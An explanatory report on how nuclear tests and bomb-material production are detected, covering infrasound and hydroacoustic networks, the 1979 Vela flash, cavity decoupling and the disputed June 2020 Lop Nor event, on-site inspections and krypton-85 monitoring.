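Infrasound is sound below about 20 cycles a second. Air absorbs very little of it, but it would escape upwards if the atmosphere did not bend it back. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a wave bends towards the ground when its upper part is in warmer air than its lower part. The air cools with height up to about 12 kilometres, warms up to about 50 because ozone absorbs sunlight, and warms again above 100. Sound bends down from these warm layers, bounces off the ground and climbs again. CEA gives its speed on such paths as about 330 metres a second.

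Winds affect whether sound returns to the ground, because sound moves with the air. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second near the ground at 15°C, but at about 330 at a height of 50 kilometres, where the air is usually a little below freezing. To come back down from there, a wave needs a wind of at least 10 metres a second in its direction of travel. At middle latitudes the high winds generally blow eastward in winter and westward in summer, so a station east of an explosion may record a strong signal in January and a weak one in July. Sound that climbs above 100 kilometres returns whatever the wind, but the thin air there absorbs much of it. Blanc (2021), in a conference talk on the monitoring network, found that signal strength varied greatly even after she corrected for these winds, so loudness alone is a poor guide to yield.

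An infrasound station has four or more microbarometers, which measure tiny changes in air pressure, spread over 1 to 9 square kilometres, according to Natural Resources Canada's *IMS Infrasound Network*. If two of them are 2 kilometres apart, a wave travelling along the line between them reaches the second about six seconds after the first, while a wave that meets the line side-on reaches both at once. A delay of three seconds puts the source about 60 degrees off the line, and a third instrument shows on which side. Analysts then find the source by crossing the bearings from two stations, according to the National Research Council. An error of two degrees in a bearing moves the estimated location by about 100 kilometres when the source is 3,000 kilometres away.

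Ocean swell and wind over mountains produce infrasound at almost every station. Local gusts are a bigger nuisance, so engineers connect each microbarometer to pipes with many inlets. One design has 144 inlets across a circle 70 metres wide. A gust presses on only a few inlets at a time and mostly averages out, while infrasound presses on all of them together.

### Chelyabinsk, Nyonoksa and the silent stations

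On 15 February 2013 a meteor broke up over the Ural Mountains near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and blew out windows for miles around. Twenty infrasound stations recorded it, the farthest 15,000 kilometres away in Antarctica (CTBTO, 2013). In *The 2013 Russian fireball largest ever detected by CTBTO infrasound sensors*, Le Pichon, Ceranna and colleagues (2013) estimated its energy at 460 kilotons from the time between wave crests, which increases with energy and is less affected by wind than loudness is. A conference abstract of the same name (2013) reports that the waves were tracked for about 45,000 kilometres, more than once round the globe. The meteor released about 900 times the 500 tonnes that Floyd gives as the network's detection threshold, so it showed how far infrasound can travel but not how small an explosion the network can detect.

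The explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian weapons range on the White Sea, was far smaller. It killed at least five people on 8 August 2019. Russian officials described a failed test of a liquid-fuelled engine, while American specialists suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. According to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, one seismic and three infrasound stations recorded the explosion, but the CTBTO published no details. There is therefore no official energy estimate to compare with Chelyabinsk's. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk.

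Then the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov, the two nearest the explosion, stopped sending data to Vienna. Bilibino and Zalesovo in Siberia followed on 13 August, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Russia had seven such stations. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that the Defence Ministry ran them and had also carried out the missile test. Russian officials told the CTBTO of "communication and network issues". Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, added that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business. He had a legal point, because the treaty is not in force and bans only nuclear explosions.

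The four stations are unlikely to have stopped by chance. If each of seven stations were down one day in ten, independently of the others, four or more would be down together on about one day in 370. A shared communications fault would make that less surprising, but the stations stopped in two pairs, days apart. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) also questions the official account on these grounds. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, an American research institute, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without sending their data. By 20 August two stations were working again and sending the missing data, and the CTBTO's head praised Russia's cooperation, according to the Stimson Center.

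A state that hosts a station can therefore withhold evidence, at least for a while. Staff in Vienna would notice the interruption because they expect regular data, and the state cannot switch off stations in other countries. But it can withhold the samples taken closest to the source, which after a real test would be the most likely to contain short-lived isotopes. If the state stopped sampling altogether instead of just delaying the data, that evidence would be permanently lost.

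### The deep sound channel

Sound in water slows down as the water gets colder and speeds up as the pressure rises. In most oceans it is slowest about a kilometre down, because the water above is warmer and the water below is under more pressure. Sound waves bend towards slower water, so sound that enters this layer keeps curving back into it and seldom touches the surface or the seabed, where it would lose energy. It spreads mostly sideways and can cross an ocean.

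Because of this layer, called the SOFAR channel, eleven stations can cover most of the seas. *Installing a Hydroacoustic Station at the Crozet Islands* explains that six of them use hydrophones floating in the channel. The other five are seismometers on islands, which record the sound after it strikes the underwater slope and turns into ground waves. They are cheaper to maintain but less sensitive. Galindo Arranz writes in *A Global Network of Hydroacoustic Stations for Monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the planners put most stations in the Southern Hemisphere, which is largely ocean. Islands and undersea ridges block sound, so several hydrophone stations have a group of three instruments on each side of an island. Each group forms a triangle about 2 kilometres wide. The sound reaches the three instruments at different times, at most 1.3 seconds apart, and these delays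 show which direction it came from.

In November 2017 the Argentine submarine *ARA San Juan* disappeared in the South Atlantic with 44 people aboard. Hydrophones off Ascension Island, about 6,000 kilometres away, and off the Crozet Islands, nearly 8,000 kilometres away, had recorded a short, sharp sound from near its last known position. A presentation by Mialle of the CTBTO describes ten arrivals that followed the direct one at Ascension, and says analysts attributed them to reflections off underwater slopes. Such echoes help locate a source because each takes a different path.

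Searchers found the wreck a year later, about 900 metres down. If the sound came from the hull collapsing, crushing its roughly 2,000 cubic metres at that depth, under a pressure of 9 million pascals, would have released at most 18 billion joules, or about 4 tonnes of TNT. A collapse at a shallower depth would have released less. On this estimate, the hydrophones detected an event of a few tonnes from across an ocean, whereas the worldwide seismic threshold is in the hundreds of tonnes. The CTBTO at first listed the signal as of unknown origin. The hydrophone data helped show where to search, but the wreck was needed to establish what had happened.

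The CTBTO certified its eleventh hydroacoustic station in June 2017 and called this part of the monitoring network complete, but the northern hydrophones at Diego Garcia had sent no data since March 2014, when their cable broke 189 kilometres from shore. Until it was repaired, detecting sound from the northern and western Indian Ocean depended on other, less well-placed instruments. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes how a ship hooked both ends of the cable off the seabed, more than a kilometre and a half down, and spliced in a new section. The hydrophones still worked, and their data reached Vienna again on 17 June 2026. All eleven stations are now fully operational, which no other part of the monitoring network has achieved.

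### The double flash

A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The fireball, at first about a million degrees hot, brightens as it grows. A shock wave then forms at its edge. The shocked air is opaque and hides the hotter gas inside, so the light dims as this shell of air cools. When the shell cools further, it becomes transparent, the light from inside escapes, and the fireball brightens again. The second flash lasts about a hundred times longer than the first and carries 99 percent of the light energy. Lightning can be as quick and other sources can be as bright, but no known natural source matches both the brightness and the timing.

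Satellites look for this pattern with bhangmeters, light sensors that record brightness from a fraction of a millisecond onwards. The United States launched its first Vela satellites, built for the purpose, in 1963, and later put bhangmeters on satellites with other main purposes, including GPS satellites. The treaty's network has no satellites, so other states depend on what the owners choose to disclose. Lightning, cosmic rays and sunlight set off the Vela sensors hundreds of thousands of times. According to *The Vela Incident* (2006), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified reports, the satellites had recorded 41 double flashes by September 1979, and other evidence had confirmed that all of them were nuclear explosions.

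### 22 September 1979

At 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979, both bhangmeters on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light, the forty-second that Vela satellites had detected. The satellite was 110,000 kilometres up, and its sensors covered an area some 4,800 kilometres across that included southern Africa and parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and Antarctica. The light dipped after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53. Glasstone and Dolan's manual puts the second peak at 0.0417 × Y^0.44 seconds, where Y is the yield in kilotons, which gives a yield of about 1.7 kilotons. The rule is less exact for small yields, but a panel of scientists that the CIA consulted that October also estimated 1.5 to 2 kilotons, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

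One of the two sensors was more sensitive than the other, so their readings should have differed by a constant ratio. They did during the first flash, but during the second the ratio drifted. This suggested an object near the satellite, because something a few metres away sits in a different part of each sensor's view, while a distant source looks the same to both.

No other evidence clearly confirmed an explosion either. Air Force flights found no debris, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. Two other Vela satellites and two early-warning satellites with bhangmeters recorded nothing, though thick cloud or a poor view could explain that. The White House asked eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT, to assess the evidence. In May 1980 they concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. They thought it more likely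 that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

The White House may have welcomed this conclusion for political reasons. Israel and South Africa were the main suspects, and Burr and Cohen (2016) note in *Vela Incident* that a confirmed Israeli test could have forced sanctions on Israel six months after President Carter had brokered its peace with Egypt. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a "whitewash". Richard Garwin, a physicist on the panel, had at first offered two-to-one odds that the flash was a bomb, but later changed his mind. Still, whether the panel's argument about the sensors is correct depends on the physics.

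In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), Wright and De Geer attack that argument in two ways. First, they blame the ageing satellite. A bhangmeter stopped subtracting background light once a flash triggered it, and as the satellite turned, that light began to affect the record, usually after about 100 milliseconds. In tests after the event, this happened after as little as 2 milliseconds, early enough to distort the record of the second flash. The panel had compared the signal with those from twelve earlier explosions but had cut each record off where this effect began. Because of a memory fault, the later part of the satellite's records from 1972 to 1978 was also missing, so nobody knew how the ageing satellite would record a complete explosion.

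Their second argument is against a meteoroid strike as the cause. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 faces, and most debris from a struck panel flies off at right angles to it, away from the sensors' view. The rest would be a spray of hundreds or thousands of particles, and there is no obvious reason it would arrive in two bursts. None of the hundred or so unexplained signals in the Vela records had the right double shape and timing on both sensors.

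One of their calculations is wrong. They multiply the share of unexplained signals about as faint as this one or fainter (39 of 83) by the share that lasted longer than 100 milliseconds (3 of 83), get 0.017, and conclude that chance would produce such a signal once in 5,000 events. But 0.017 is already the probability for each event, so the answer is about once in 60. The case against the meteoroid rests on the signal's shape and its length of 380 milliseconds, since no unexplained signal lasted more than about 300.

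The sound evidence may be stronger, but few people have seen it. Alan Berman, then research director of the Naval Research Laboratory, led a team of about 30 scientists who searched records from American underwater listening systems. Berman (2019), in *The VELA Incident*, writes that every sensor with a clear path picked up a large signal, while sensors behind undersea ridges did not. He writes that the arrival times pointed to the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession between Africa and Antarctica, and that part of the sound had bounced off the Antarctic continental shelf. Ruina refused to believe in this reflection. The *San Juan* echoes show that such reflections happen, but they don't confirm this one. Berman claimed only a preponderance of evidence, and he knew of a CIA sensor system that should have detected an explosion but had not.

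Berman is wrong about the timing he calls a "smoking gun". He recalls that the flash came exactly ten minutes before sunrise on the islands' highest peak, as was customary for American and Soviet tests. But it came at 00:53 GMT, a day before the equinox, when it was about 3:30 in the morning there by the sun and sunrise was more than two hours away. The scientists consulted by the CIA had noted that testing at night was unusual. Berman was writing forty years later, and the error is a reason for caution about his other details.

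In a companion paper of the same title, De Geer and Wright (2018) add evidence from sheep. Grazing animals concentrate iodine-131 in their thyroid glands, and an American laboratory found it in sheep slaughtered in Melbourne in October and November 1979. Winds could have carried a cloud from the Prince Edward Islands over south-eastern Australia, where rain would have washed it out. Only about 3 percent of the iodine would have remained by early November. Iodine-131 is the only fission product in the case, so the fission cannot be dated from a ratio of isotopes, the method chemists used in 1949.

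On the public evidence, the flash more likely came from a small nuclear test than from a meteoroid. It had the right shape and timing for a nuclear explosion, and the sound and the iodine are consistent with the same place and date. The evidence is much weaker than it was for the Soviet test in 1949, because nobody collected debris that would reveal a bomb's material or design. The evidence for who was responsible is weaker still. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb at sea, and American nuclear analysts doubted that South Africa had the skill to build such a small one. Israel has denied responsibility.

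The Navy's report of about 300 pages remains classified, so outsiders cannot check the sound data. The hydrophones now at the Crozet Islands are only about 1,100 kilometres from the suspected site, and every treaty signatory can access their recordings.

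## Muffled explosions and the disputed event of June 2020

A government can hide the flash of a nuclear test from satellites by testing underground, and can try to weaken the seismic waves by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. In February 2026 the United States accused China of using decoupling to hide a test on 22 June 2020. The public evidence is a faint recording from one station in Kazakhstan, and independent seismologists have been unable to confirm or refute the accusation.

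### How a cavity weakens the waves

A bomb packed closely in rock crushes the stone around it and sends out strong waves. In a large cavity, much of the energy goes into heating the air and raising its pressure, as Dengler explains, and the gas pushes on the walls far less violently. If the push is weak enough, the rock springs back instead of breaking, and much smaller waves travel away. Seismologists compare the true yield with the apparent yield, the size of a well-coupled explosion that would make equally strong waves:

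true yield = D × apparent yield,

where D is the decoupling factor.

The best measurement of D comes from two American explosions in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. In October 1964 a 5.3-kiloton bomb called Salmon, with salt packed closely around it, left a cavity that stayed open. In December 1966 the Americans exploded a 380-tonne bomb called Sterling inside that cavity. The waves from both crossed the same rock, so seismologists could allow for the difference in yield and attribute the remaining difference in the waves to the cavity. Sterling's waves were like those of a well-coupled bomb of about 5 tonnes, about 70 times smaller than its actual yield.

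That is the strongest reduction on record, according to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's 2012 review. The review expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in harder rock. Soviet experiments with chemical explosives in limestone achieved about 5 to 10, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026). Muffling is also weaker at high frequencies, which stations near the explosion can record before the rock absorbs them. A state with instruments close to a suspected site therefore loses less of the signal than one monitoring from another continent.

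Sterling was a favourable case for muffling because a much larger bomb had already made the cavity. A secret tester could hardly set off a five-kiloton explosion unnoticed to make a cavity for a smaller test. It would have to dig the cavity instead, and satellites can spot the excavated rock.

### How large a test could stay hidden

The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that nobody could confidently hide an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons from a fully working treaty network. A tester would have to conceal the digging, keep all the radioactive gas in the ground and predict the bomb's yield correctly. A larger yield than planned could give a hidden test away. In 1957 an American safety experiment called Coulomb-C had an unexpected yield of 500 tonnes, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by Rodgers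 and Bermudez for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

Ten years later the National Research Council lowered the limit for Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It judged that a tester there would have to stay below one kiloton, even with full muffling, to keep the chance of detection to 10 percent. Its detection threshold of 20 tonnes for Lop Nor, China's test site, implies an even lower limit. For the same 10 percent chance there, the apparent yield would have to be about 8 tonnes, which corresponds to a true yield of 160 to 320 tonnes if muffling reduces the signal by a factor of 20 to 40.

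Critics of the treaty can accept this arithmetic and still think the risk serious, because a test of a few hundred tonnes may be worth hiding. According to the 2012 review, tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield bombs, and tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help a state improve its designs. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify a ban in Russia and China, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute.

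Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, considers the 2020 event more significant than the smallest nuclear experiments because it was far larger, but this holds only if the event was nuclear. Kitov thinks a muffled explosion of about one kiloton could escape seismographs, although he expects gas leaking through cracks in hard rock to reveal it. North Korea's 2009 test may have squeezed the surrounding rock into a tight seal. A muffled explosion does not do this, so the tester runs a real risk of a leak, though monitors cannot count on one.

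### The accusation and the denial

DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February. He claimed that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and prepared for others "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. He said China had used decoupling to hide this work and had carried out one such test on 22 June 2020.

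The United States had already voiced suspicions in August 2019, when the State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not accuse it of violating the treaty. In its 2020 report, the department complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to Chinese seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM.

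On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, spoke at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, 720 kilometres away, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China's Nuclear Test* identifies the station as PS23, one of the treaty network's primary stations. It is an array of seismometers at Makanchi, near the Chinese border.

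Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the source was anything but a single explosion, and thought it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast. He would not estimate the yield or tell the American broadcaster NPR whether Washington had evidence beyond the public seismic readings (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

China's foreign ministry had already answered the first speech. On 11 February its spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was fabricating a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that he intended to resume them. Both governments have an interest in their version of events, so the recording is worth examining closely.

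### Two events, twelve seconds apart

On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd, the CTBTO's head, said that the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion, and that closer analysis had not changed this. On 17 February he added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 09:18 GMT on 22 June, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below 500 tonnes, the level at which the network can identify an explosion consistent with a nuclear test, and these data alone were not enough to establish the cause.

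Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organization did not mention the two events at first. Its two statements are compatible if the first covered only signals clear enough to resemble a test. But readers could easily take the first statement to mean that the network had recorded nothing, and Rodgers and Bermudez cited it to support their finding that public earthquake databases showed no event at the site.

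The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events do not match the American account well. They are about 59 kilometres apart and, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests*, more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site. SWP places the event beneath the site. From Makanchi, the directions to the site and to both sets of coordinates are within about four degrees of each other, so the disagreement is mainly about distance.

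With only one station, analysts have to estimate distance from the time between the arrival of the P-wave and the S-wave. If two weak events occurred 12 seconds apart, an analyst who matched the P-wave of one with the S-wave of the other would misplace the source by more than 140 kilometres. There is no sign that anyone made this mistake, but the possibility shows why a location based on one station deserves little confidence. The Norwegian institute NORSAR found a signal at the same time in its own analysis, but it also cautioned that it could not determine the location precisely.

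NORSAR's analysis supports the American case in one respect, which is that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as they usually are in an explosion. But NORSAR noted that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when the observations come from a single good station, and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

SWP interprets the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, arguing that such a pair fits neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. This could be right, but small earthquakes often come in quick succession. Strong muffling depends on the cavity's walls holding, so a collapse within seconds would suggest that the muffling was only partial. If the CTBTO's coordinates are even roughly correct, the two events were also too far apart to involve the same cavity.

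### Satellite pictures and a second search

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nor's northern tunnel area taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second date being three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change but considered this inconclusive. China could have used another part of the large site, and a small explosion deep in a tunnel might leave no sign visible from above. Construction at the site over several years, including at least one new tunnel, is consistent with preparations for testing, but Russia and the United States have also been building at their own test sites.

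Kitov looked for weaker signals in the treaty network's data by matching waveforms, a method that can reveal a faint new event near an old one. He searched an area around Lop Nor for 21 to 23 June, using records of 76 earlier events as templates. The search found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which Kitov takes as a hint that most were blasts at open-pit mines or other industrial sites. He does not name the time zone. If he means GMT, the hint is weak, because those hours are about noon to 9 p.m. in local solar time at Lop Nor.

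His paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and analysts have not checked by hand the 30 events the computer found. He did not know what time of day to search for, although the CTBTO had published it, and he did not connect any of the events to a nuclear test. His templates came from a catalogue that began in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so the search could not match a new signal to a known Chinese nuclear explosion, though it could show what else was shaking the region.

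The CTBTO's analysts had listed only one event in that area on 22 June, of magnitude 3.87, at 10:38 GMT. Rodgers and Bermudez found the same event in American records, at magnitude 4.1 and about 200 kilometres from the site, and thought it unlikely to be connected. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) describes how a larger earthquake can hide a small explosion, in that case a buried charge of 1.7 tons. The 10:38 event came 80 minutes after the disputed signals, too late to hide them.

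### How many tonnes?

The yield formula for hard rock at Lop Nor gives

10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 0.0054 kilotons,

or about 5 tonnes, if the rock took up the full force of the explosion. For events below magnitude 4, however, the National Research Council replaces 0.75 with 1, which gives 20 tonnes. Multiplying by the possible decoupling factors produces a wide range of true yields:

| Formula | Well coupled | Muffled 20 times | Muffled 40 times | Muffled 70 times |
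|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 0.75 | 5 tonnes | 110 tonnes | 220 tonnes | 380 tonnes |
| Factor of 1 | 20 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 800 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |

The usual error in a single station's magnitude would roughly double or halve each figure. Published estimates fall within the same range. NORSAR calculated 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi, and SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tonnes to the State Department. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, told NPR that the signal would fit an explosion of perhaps tens of tonnes, but that a large cavity could hide hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton.

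The last column is probably too high. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but according to Liang, China's earlier underground tests there were in granite or other rock. In such rock, a factor of 20 to 40 would be more realistic, and the true yield would be about 110 to 800 tonnes. These figures agree with DiNanno's "hundreds of tons", but they are not measurements, because every number to the right of the first column depends on assuming that there was a cavity.

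SWP's argument that the explosion was probably nuclear is partly circular. SWP reasons that 200 to 400 tonnes would be too much for a permitted experiment with chemical explosives, but the explosion was that large only if a cavity muffled it. The only public reason to assume muffling is the American claim that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, 5 to 20 tonnes of explosive would produce the signal, and a mine could use that much.

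### Why the recording does not settle it

A strong P-wave makes an explosion more likely, but how likely depends on how probable one thought it was beforehand. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same recording and reach different conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten small explosions would produce such a recording at Makanchi, and that one in ten small earthquakes would too. The recording then multiplies the odds of an explosion by nine. Someone who initially put the chance of an explosion at 1 percent should now put it at about 8 percent. Someone who started at 25 percent, because of secret intelligence or the construction at Lop Nor, should now put it at 75 percent.

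There are good reasons to start with a low probability that the event was a nuclear test. Earthquakes of this size or larger happen hundreds of times a day worldwide, and the region around Lop Nor has many of them, as well as mining. One reason to start higher is that the Americans may know more than they have published, but other governments cannot give much weight to evidence they have not seen.

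Researchers had enough data on the March 2003 event near Lop Nor to combine several tests and identify it as an earthquake, but its waves were about 35 times larger than those of the June 2020 event. For 2020 they have one useful station, and its data allow only one test, the wave ratio. Even a perfectly measured ratio could not show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

Fission products could prove that the explosion was nuclear, but no government has announced detecting any from June 2020. Any xenon released that month would have disappeared within weeks or months. Recordings from Chinese stations close to the site would help determine the location and the wave ratios, and China could release them without revealing anything about its weapons. A match with recordings of China's earlier tests could place the source within a few kilometres of a known test. The United States could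 publish more of what it knows, although SWP notes that it may need to protect its intelligence sources.

The two sides could also disagree about what counts as a violation. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets the ban as covering any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Liang reports that all the negotiating parties understood it this way. Experiments with plutonium that stay below that point are legal, and the United States still conducts them in Nevada. A seismograph in Kazakhstan cannot show whether a very small experiment set off a self-sustaining chain reaction.

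### Sending inspectors

The treaty has a procedure for such disputes. A state can first ask another to explain a suspicious event, directly or through the CTBTO, and the other has 48 hours to answer. If that fails, any member can request an on-site inspection, using data from the monitoring network, its own intelligence or both. The Executive Council, made up of 51 member states, must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of them must vote in favour. Twenty-two council members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

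The inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. Up to 40 of them can stay for 60 days, or 130 with an extension. The inspected state must let them in, although it can shield sensitive installations that have nothing to do with the suspected test. They begin by flying over the area, taking photographs and using portable seismometers to detect aftershocks. They also test soil and gas samples for radioactivity. If the evidence justifies it, they can ask the Council for permission to drill into the suspected cavity, where nearly all the fission products of a contained explosion would remain.

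Inspectors looking for the gas need to start quickly because it decays. After six days, 45 percent of the xenon-133 would remain. If there was a nuclear explosion in June 2020, inspectors arriving in late 2026 would find neither xenon nor argon-37, but about 86 percent of the caesium-137 would remain in the rock. They could still confirm or rule out a nuclear explosion by drilling, if they knew where to drill.

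That might be difficult in this case. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction. The CTBTO's two locations are 59 kilometres apart, so no single inspection area could include both, and an area covering either of them would leave out the Lop Nor test site. The requesting state would have to choose between inspecting one of those locations and inspecting the test site it suspects. If the inspectors found nothing, that state could still argue that they had searched the wrong place.

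None of this is available yet, because the treaty is not in force. Osugi suggests that voluntary notices of large chemical explosions could also have prevented the suspicion, but an ordinary blast of 5 to 20 tonnes would have been far too small to report. Governments could agree on visits without the treaty. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited the other four established nuclear powers to observe its Nevada site, but China and Russia declined. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites.

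### The rehearsal in Namibia

The CTBTO is practising inspections in the Erongo region of western Namibia. About 250 experts are taking part from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The organization shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment and set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. It had held only two such exercises before, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

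For the field exercise in Erongo, a team of specialists wrote a scenario and planted physical evidence for inspectors to find, since nobody has tested a bomb there. Hartman (2026) reports in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that the inspectors are searching about 900 square kilometres. Some participants play the inspectors, others play the state under inspection, and a third group represents the governments that asked for the search. Floyd told Chernenko that the planted evidence includes no nuclear material and that experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, are taking part. He values the realism because planners cannot foresee every problem on paper.

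Africanews describes the exercise as a test of whether inspectors can deliver when needed. It can show how well they organize a search, handle their equipment and keep a secure record of their samples. Without radioactive material, though, it can hardly show whether they would detect the traces of a small muffled explosion. The outside evaluators cannot give a full verdict until the exercise ends. They will also have no real Executive Council vote to assess, in which 30 governments would have to decide within four days whether to send inspectors into a nuclear power based on a recording like the one from Makanchi.

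## Signs of bomb-material production

A government has to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium before it can test a bomb, and the factories that make these materials run for years. They release gas, heat and a few particles, and they use electricity. These signs are much weaker than those of an explosion, and ordinary power stations and factories produce similar ones.

Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Workers dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Bombs can also be made from uranium, after enrichment plants raise its share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first weapon.

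### Xenon over Germany

In 1944 General Groves asked Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Los Alamos, whether aircraft could detect German reactors that made plutonium. Alvarez proposed collecting xenon-133, a gas that the test-ban treaty's stations now look for. The gas is short-lived, so any in the air must have come from recent fission. American aircraft collected air over Germany, and analysts found none.

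Germany had no working reactor, so the result was correct. But it was weak evidence on its own, because intact fuel holds in most of its xenon. A reactor might release little until workers dissolved the fuel, and if they waited 30 days to do so, only 2 percent of the xenon-133 would remain. Houghton writes in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence that in 1944 the Americans discovered that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. They had captured scientific papers as well as the results of the flights.

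### Krypton-85 and the Soviet stockpile

Reprocessing plants usually let fuel cool for months, by which time the xenon has decayed. Krypton-85 remains because its half-life is 10.8 years. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, explains that the gas escapes when workers chop up the fuel rods and dissolve them in nitric acid. Filters catch most of the dust and iodine, but krypton is as unreactive as xenon and goes up the chimney. Extracting 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium from fuel that has cooled for a year releases about 110 trillion becquerels of krypton-85.

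The United States and Britain began using krypton to track Soviet plutonium production soon after the war. In trials at Hanford, the American plutonium works, operators deliberately released iodine-131 and krypton-85 so that researchers could practise detecting them. British Canberra aircraft with compressors in their bomb bays then bottled air above 6 kilometres. Gas takes about a week to rise that far and mixes on the way, so the samples reflected the total in the atmosphere more than any one plant's latest release. According to Burr, the Americans also used U-2 flights disguised as weather research, an air base in Argentina, and refrigerator-sized collectors that fitted inside embassies, with or without the host government's consent.

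Analysts estimated Soviet output by subtraction:

plutonium = (K − K₀) / k,

where K is all the krypton-85 ever released, K₀ is the part that came from other countries, and k is the amount released for each kilogram of plutonium. To get K, they had to add back what had decayed. The gas loses about 6 percent a year, so krypton released 10.8 years earlier counts double.

Subtracting K₀ from K magnifies the relative error. If K is 1,000 units and K₀ is 600, each known to within 5 percent, the remainder is 400, with an error of about 58, or 15 percent. The Americans knew their own releases, and Britain and Canada could share theirs. But a 1951 memorandum in Burr's collection already identified other countries' production as a problem, and the French programme later made it worse. Another 1951 document says that scientists knew too little about how krypton spreads through the atmosphere.

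The value of k is also uncertain. Schoeppner gives 17 trillion becquerels per kilogram of plutonium for weapon-grade fuel from a heavy-water reactor, and at least 32 trillion for fuel from an ordinary power reactor. Assuming the wrong fuel could make an estimate wrong by a factor of two. Submarine fuel also releases krypton but contains little plutonium. In *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*, von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986) could derive only a rough upper limit for Soviet plutonium from public information. They could not make a similar estimate for enriched uranium. Enrichment doesn't split atoms, so it produces no krypton.

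Krypton-85's long half-life made this method possible, but it has also let the gas build up in the atmosphere, which makes the method less useful. *Update and improvement of the global krypton-85 emission inventory* estimates that the atmosphere held 5.5 × 10¹⁸ becquerels at the end of 2009, nearly all from large reprocessing plants, or about 1.3 becquerels per cubic metre of air if spread evenly. Using measurements from Tsukuba in Japan, *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* recommends a detection threshold of 0.14 becquerels per cubic metre, about a tenth of that background.

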